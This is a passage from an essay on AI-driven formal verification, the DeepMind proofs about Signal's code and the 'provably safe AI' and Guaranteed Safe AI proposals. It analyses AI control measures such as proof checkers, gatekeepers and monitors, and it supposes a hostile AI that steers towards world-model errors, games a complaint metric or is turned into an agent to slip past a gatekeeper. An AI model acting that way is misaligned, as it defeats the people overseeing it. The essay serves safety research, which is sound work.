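Dafny and Verus pass many small proof steps to automatic solvers, whereas in Lean the model had to supply more of the proof. Most tasks asked for a single function, and the solutions were typically under 100 lines. When the researchers inspected a sample of the successes by hand, they found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. The proofs in these cases were valid, but they didn't prove what people had intended.

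Bursuc and colleagues also tried an easier test in which the model receives the program and only has to help prove it correct. They reported that success in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, but 68% was one model's score and 96% was the combined score of several. The best single model scored 89%, still a large improvement. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the paper's co-authors, repeated the 68% and 96% figures in a talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025).

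Progress since then has been fast. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services and Case Western Reserve University. The system settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of Lean problems also used in the 2025 study. The nine models had together solved 25% of these, but the comparison is inexact because the newer system could also settle a task by proving a statement false. In another test, it resolved 597 of 600 proof obligations. The researchers called these benchmarks "close to saturation".

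Results on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competition problems in Rust, also improved. The best model originally proved 13.95% of the given solutions correct on its first attempt. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean, then tried nine models on a sample of ten theorems. Every current frontier model proved nearly all of them. Giving the models more time to reason mostly raised the cost.

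Larger programs are harder to verify. *Vero*, a benchmark published in August 2026, has 43 software projects, each made of several modules. The best system wrote and fully verified 27 of them, and no system tested could do this for 10 of the others. The benchmark favours code that translates cleanly into Lean, and it contains no concurrent protocols, so it leaves out some of the software that is hardest to verify.

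De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who keeps changing a program and resubmitting it, and gets "NOT VERIFIED" every time. AI systems now revise and resubmit programs in much the same way, but boredom doesn't stop them, and they often succeed.

### The attempts to verify Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the code library that implements Signal's encryption. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues explain that an agent first wrote specifications in Lean with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs, which counted only if Lean's trusted checker confirmed that they proved the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. To rely on these proofs, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions.

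The Signal proofs are about the compiled machine code, so a compiler bug of the kind Yang and colleagues looked for can't invalidate them. They show, for example, that an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The work took four weeks. According to a press report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), the agents found no new vulnerabilities. As a check, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code and proved in each case that the altered program violated a security property.

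The researchers verified only a small test program, linked to libsignal, that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proofs rest on standard assumptions about the underlying cryptography and exclude key generation. They also exclude group chats, the phone apps and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes, as *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) notes. People still have 26,000 trusted lines to read, three times as many as in seL4's entire C code.

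In his 2025 talk, Tegmark said that he and the Beneficial AI Foundation were separately verifying Signal, and that it would be the first formally verified messaging app. Bhargavan (2026), reporting from the workshop in *Software Verification in Lean*, wrote that in April 2026 the foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced Signal Shot, a challenge to the wider community to verify Signal. The foundation has also been verifying a cryptographic library that Signal uses, and Tegmark's 2026 slides describe a tool that lists every assumption and unfinished proof, with a reason for each. DeepMind's proofs cover far more of a working system than De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought possible, though they don't amount to a verified app.

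### The 2010 exchange

In *More Debate, Please!* (January 2010), Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, wrote that the 1979 paper had proved to be "rather misguided". He cited two Turing Awards for verification research. Amir Pnueli won one for using temporal logic to reason about programs that run continuously. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis shared the other for model checking, in which a computer explores every state that a model of a system can reach. Vardi still thought the journal had been right to publish the paper, but said it should have printed an opposing article alongside it.

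De Millo and Lipton were annoyed, and in *Why Do We Need Cyber-Security?* (2010) Lipton asked why the United States needed a new cybersecurity chief if verification worked. In *Too Much Debate?* (2010), De Millo and Lipton stood by their predictions that human-written proofs of real systems would not work without social processes and that formally specifying real systems would remain "impossibly difficult". They suggested that verification researchers had silently used the 1979 paper as a guide to more modest goals. Their evidence was that these researchers rarely cited it, but one would also expect this if the researchers thought the paper was wrong. Vardi apologised for any slight and declined to argue about the paper's merits, but offered to publish a new article by De Millo and Lipton with a reply.

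De Millo and Lipton's 2010 prediction about human-written proofs is much narrower than the original. In 1979 they and Perlis dismissed formal verifications "no matter how obtained", and said that even an automatic verifier would never approve a complex real program. By 2010 seL4 had already refuted this, with a proof that people wrote and Isabelle checked. The restated prediction is true only if a "human proof" means one that people check without a machine, and Maurer had conceded in 1979 that nobody could really read a formal verification.

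Their prediction about specifications has held up better. De Millo and Lipton asked where the formal specifications were for Windows 7 and for the thousands of iPhone apps that people downloaded every day. There were none, and most software still has none. But seL4 and CompCert show that real systems can be specified, and DeepMind's researchers specified the security properties they cared about without describing everything libsignal does. The lack of specifications elsewhere may have more to do with money than with difficulty. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, the bugs have cost less than the proofs would have, so few companies had a reason to pay for a proof or the specification it needs.

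## Which of the objections apply to provably safe AI?

The proofs about seL4, CompCert and Signal concern mathematical descriptions of a computer, but the computer in a phone or an aircraft is a physical object. The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, concluded from this that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of what a program will do. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but can learn only from experience about the physical events a program causes in a machine. For example, one can prove that the division program turns 17 and 5 into 3 remainder 2, but not that a particular chip will do so tomorrow.

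De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said that program proofs fail because nobody reads them. Fetzer's objection would stand even if every mathematician had read the proof and found no errors in it. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) reports that Fetzer also thought the three had confused proofs with the proof sketches that mathematicians publish.

In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers said that Fetzer was attacking a "straw man". They said that they knew of no published claim to an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and that many technical papers had carefully stated the limits of proof. Fetzer answered that he had found the claim in Hoare and Dijkstra. He denied calling verification useless, but said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it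 can guarantee a program's performance.

Hoare wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program in any given environment could, in principle, be deduced from its text. Barwise, a logician, noted that "environment" could mean either the machine's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Hoare's claim is defensible for the model but false for the surroundings. Barwise thought verification was ordinary applied mathematics, whose results are as good as the fit between model and world. For computers the fit is usually excellent. But he distinguished the correctness of a program from that of a whole computer system, which also depends on its users and surroundings, and he thought the models of whole systems were much worse.

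Paulson (2025) writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. The developers of the seL4 operating system kernel still test its speed, the code that the proof assumes to be correct, and whether its interface does what they intended. So for a kernel, Fetzer's argument is mainly a reason to keep testing. It is more serious for an AI system whose safety depends on what happens to people, laboratories and power grids.

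### Two proposals for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that people should run powerful AI only in the form of programs that come with proofs of safety. The process has five steps:

1. *Learning.* A neural network learns how to do a task, as networks do now.
2. *Specifying.* People write down what the system must and must not do, with help from AI.
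3. *Programming.* An AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary code. It either writes the code directly or extracts it from the network by mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside.
4. *Proving.* An AI writes a proof that the code meets the specification and attaches it to the code. George Necula had introduced such "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s, for much simpler properties.
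5. *Checking.* The hardware checks the proof and refuses to run the code if the proof fails.

Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the code and the proof, as long as it doesn't also write the checker. The same idea works for single actions. An AI that nobody understands proposes an action with a proof that the action is safe, and a gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof passes the checker. Omohundro has since emphasised this version. It avoids an objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro agrees that proving things directly about such networks is probably impractical, but a gatekeeper needs a proof only about the network's output.

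Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This reasoning works for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, but not for the physical world. If the only axiom is that a lock has a keyhole, nobody can prove that the lock resists hairpins, but it may resist them anyway. And a proof that it resists hairpins wouldn't show that a burglar can't drill through the door.

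*Guaranteed Safe AI* is a broader family of approaches, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier assesses whether the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

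| Component | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | none | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | none | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | no quantitative guarantee | 6: testing that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

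A verifier may prove that the system never violates the specification, or only that the chance of a violation is below some limit. But even a proof that the chance is zero assumes that the world model is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof of safety over n steps justifies a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. A hostile AI could steer towards situations in which the model is wrong, so an ε estimated from ordinary use would be too low.

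### Cheap checking and AI provers

Omohundro has connected the 1979 paper with AI safety, but applying its objections to these proposals one by one is an inference. The objection about unread proofs loses most of its force. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a complete proof checker for the Metamath system takes 300 lines of Python. Dalrymple and colleagues reserve their highest verifier level for proofs that people can read, but add that the level below is enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the checker. Human readers, whom De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought indispensable, are still needed, but only to read a few hundred lines once. They have to read them carefully, because a faulty checker may accept a false theorem, as the Lean bug showed, even if Tegmark and Omohundro are right that the most powerful AI can't prove one.

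The objection that nobody could automate verification has weakened too. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro considered programming and proving to be the two hard steps. They expected AI to help by breaking proofs into parts, since the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. If a proof takes 40 yes-or-no choices, there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. Splitting it into two lemmas of 20 choices each leaves about two million. AI provers have since improved enough to produce the Signal proofs.

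De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also worried that changing a program would ruin its proof. An AI prover can often repair the proof, but the proof also relies on a model of the world, which can become wrong even if the program stays the same. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars as they get used to them. They suggest monitoring the system for signs that its world model is wrong and verifying it only for a limited period at a time. They also suggest keeping a simpler backup controller, since nobody can safely switch off a car's controller on a motorway.

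### Specifying what is safe

Nobody knows how to write "never give harmful advice" formally, even though it looks shorter than the specification for division. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. If the rule were instead that the AI must never give advice it believes to be harmful, someone would have to find out what a neural network believes. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until an AI starts to reduce it by discouraging people from complaining. Such an AI would be searching for loopholes, unlike Maurer's workers who obey every rule slavishly.

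Some useful properties are much easier to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or stop after a set time. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts can also help. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is easier to define.

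AI can also help to write specifications, but this brings back the 1979 paper's point about deriving a program and its specification independently. If the same AI writes both, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the proof will still be valid. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, but that gives little protection if those people approve drafts they don't understand.

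Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Regulators and rival experts can then challenge the assumptions, which is an advantage, but making them explicit doesn't make them true.

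### The DNA synthesiser

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to refuse to operate without a proof of safety, so that terrorists with a capable AI couldn't use one to make a virus. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that the DNA is safe for humans, and said it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant a much simpler requirement, where a biosafety board might approve a list of sequences and the machine would make only those.

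Call the list L. The controller is then very short:

```
if s is in L then
    make s
else
    refuse
```

The specification is that the controller never orders the machine to make a sequence outside L. The proof has two cases. If s is in L, the controller orders s, which the specification allows. If s isn't in L, the controller orders nothing. This covers every possible request, even from an AI far cleverer than the board, and it requires no biology. But several assumptions stand between this proof and safety:

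- *The list is right.* The board judged every sequence correctly, and nobody has tampered with L since.
- *There is no way round the controller.* Nobody can replace its chip or operate the pumps directly.
- *The chemistry works.* The machine makes the sequence that the controller orders.
- *The products stay as they are.* Nobody joins two harmless sequences into a dangerous one afterwards.
- *Other machines are no easier to misuse.* Otherwise the terrorists will use one of those.

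Tegmark and Omohundro know that securing the hardware is difficult. Their list of open problems includes detecting tampering and finding hidden flaws in chips, such as a capacitor that opens a back door once a rare instruction has charged it. Andrew Dickson, who criticised both proposals in 2024, asked how a buyer could know that their machine is the one described in the proof. Rechecking the proof won't answer that, so somebody has to inspect the machine.

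A drawback of any approved list is that it will leave out nearly everything a researcher might want to try. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², possible sequences of 1,000 letters.

Proving a sequence harmless would avoid this drawback, but it would require a theorem that no use of the sequence will injure anyone. The proof would have to account for how human bodies work and for whatever people may do with the product. Dickson noted that in 2022 researchers had simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may do its damage over years.

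The proposals don't make the difference clear. The 2023 paper calls for AI to make only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans", so Hatfield-Dodds's reading was reasonable. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is feasible, though a slightly altered pathogen might get past a list of exact sequences. Elsewhere they describe an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. That needs a model of how molecular structure leads to disease, and nobody has one in nearly enough detail. A machine that uses an approved list doesn't need such a model, because the board makes the biological judgements. In Maurer's terms, the proof establishes program correctness, and the board is responsible for specification correctness.

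### What a guarantee leaves out

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the book's website, answers "No." They think a proof of safety is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the world works. Their example is rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. A proof from the circuit diagram may show that a program can't change memory cell 2, but if the program changes cells 1 and 3 rapidly enough, electrical interference can change cell 2 between them.

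Rowhammer is a working attack that illustrates Fetzer's objection. Dalrymple and colleagues knew that attackers had broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, and they want proofs that start from the physics of the components. Such proofs could rule out rowhammer, but they would still depend on a description of the chip, which could omit some other effect.

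Dickson used a Mars landing to show how much can lie outside a proof. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover in 2021. Historically about half of all Mars missions had failed, but by one analysis software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would have left about four fifths of it. Omohundro answers that engineers in every field already use simplified models to design things that work, and that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems if they design new ones to be verifiable. This is a good answer for locks, chips and perhaps bridges, but it is less convincing for systems that deal with people, because engineers don't design the people.

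David Manheim, who supports this research, chose self-driving cars as a case where proofs could work despite that, using a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Under these rules, a car near a pedestrian must be able to accelerate throughout its response time, then brake, and still stop 50 centimetres short. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, has a response time of one second, and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s². It covers 11 metres and reaches 12 m/s before braking, then needs 12²/(2·6) = 12 metres to stop. The total is 23 metres, so a pedestrian 24 metres away is safe. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 35 metres and hits the pedestrian, although the proof, which assumed braking at 6 m/s², is still valid.

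Manheim first wrote that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A reader objected with several counterexamples, including slippery roads, and Manheim eventually changed "have" to "cause". Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety as long as the assumptions hold, and Manheim added the qualification to his title. This was the kind of social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis admired. It improved a claim that Manheim drew from the proof and that no proof checker would have tested.

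De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's warning about the Titanic effect therefore still applies, though more to some versions of provable safety than to others. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the only absolutely trustworthy information comes from mathematical proof, and people who believe that about a physical machine may stop looking for problems. Dalrymple and colleagues, unlike Euclid's designers, recommend several layers of protection, including monitors and backup systems.

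A gatekeeper also protects only what is behind it. Hatfield-Dodds points out that anyone can turn an AI that only answers questions into one that acts, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro would put gatekeepers on the infrastructure that such an AI would attack. He and Tegmark would also require powerful hardware everywhere to block unproved code. But Omohundro has conceded that models small enough to run on a phone may become dangerous, and that the transition to provably safe technology could involve "great hardship and loss of life".

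### Did the 1979 paper set computing back?

Omohundro blames the 1979 paper for part of the difficulty. He has called it the "tragic peak" of scepticism about formal methods and says it set computer science back decades, with disastrous consequences for security.

The paper may have done some harm. If it discouraged students and funders, as Gasarch reported some people believe, proof assistants and libraries of verified code may have arrived later than they would have otherwise. But nobody has measured the effect, and the evidence falls far short of showing that the paper caused a delay of decades. A simpler explanation for most of the delay is that verification took a lot of work, both before the paper appeared and thirty years later, at the time of seL4. Researchers kept working on it throughout. Proofs have recently become much easier to produce because of machine learning on a scale that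 nobody could have attempted in 1979, whatever De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had written.

### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, describes the original aim, from early 2024, as showing that frontier AI can deliver economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical domains. ARIA invited proposals for a general-purpose system to do this, but later cancelled that part, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

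In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the change by saying that frontier AI had advanced so fast that it no longer made sense to pay for specialised AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA decided instead to make the tools broader and more powerful, and to apply them to cybersecurity. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, directs the programme. In early December 2026 ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* page still listed it as open.

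ARIA attributes its programme's new focus to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model the physical world. Still, the change brings the programme closer to problems that people already know how to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro put cybersecurity first among the easier challenges in 2023, and Google DeepMind's Signal proofs are work of this kind. Nobody has produced a comparable proof that a general-purpose AI system will not harm people.
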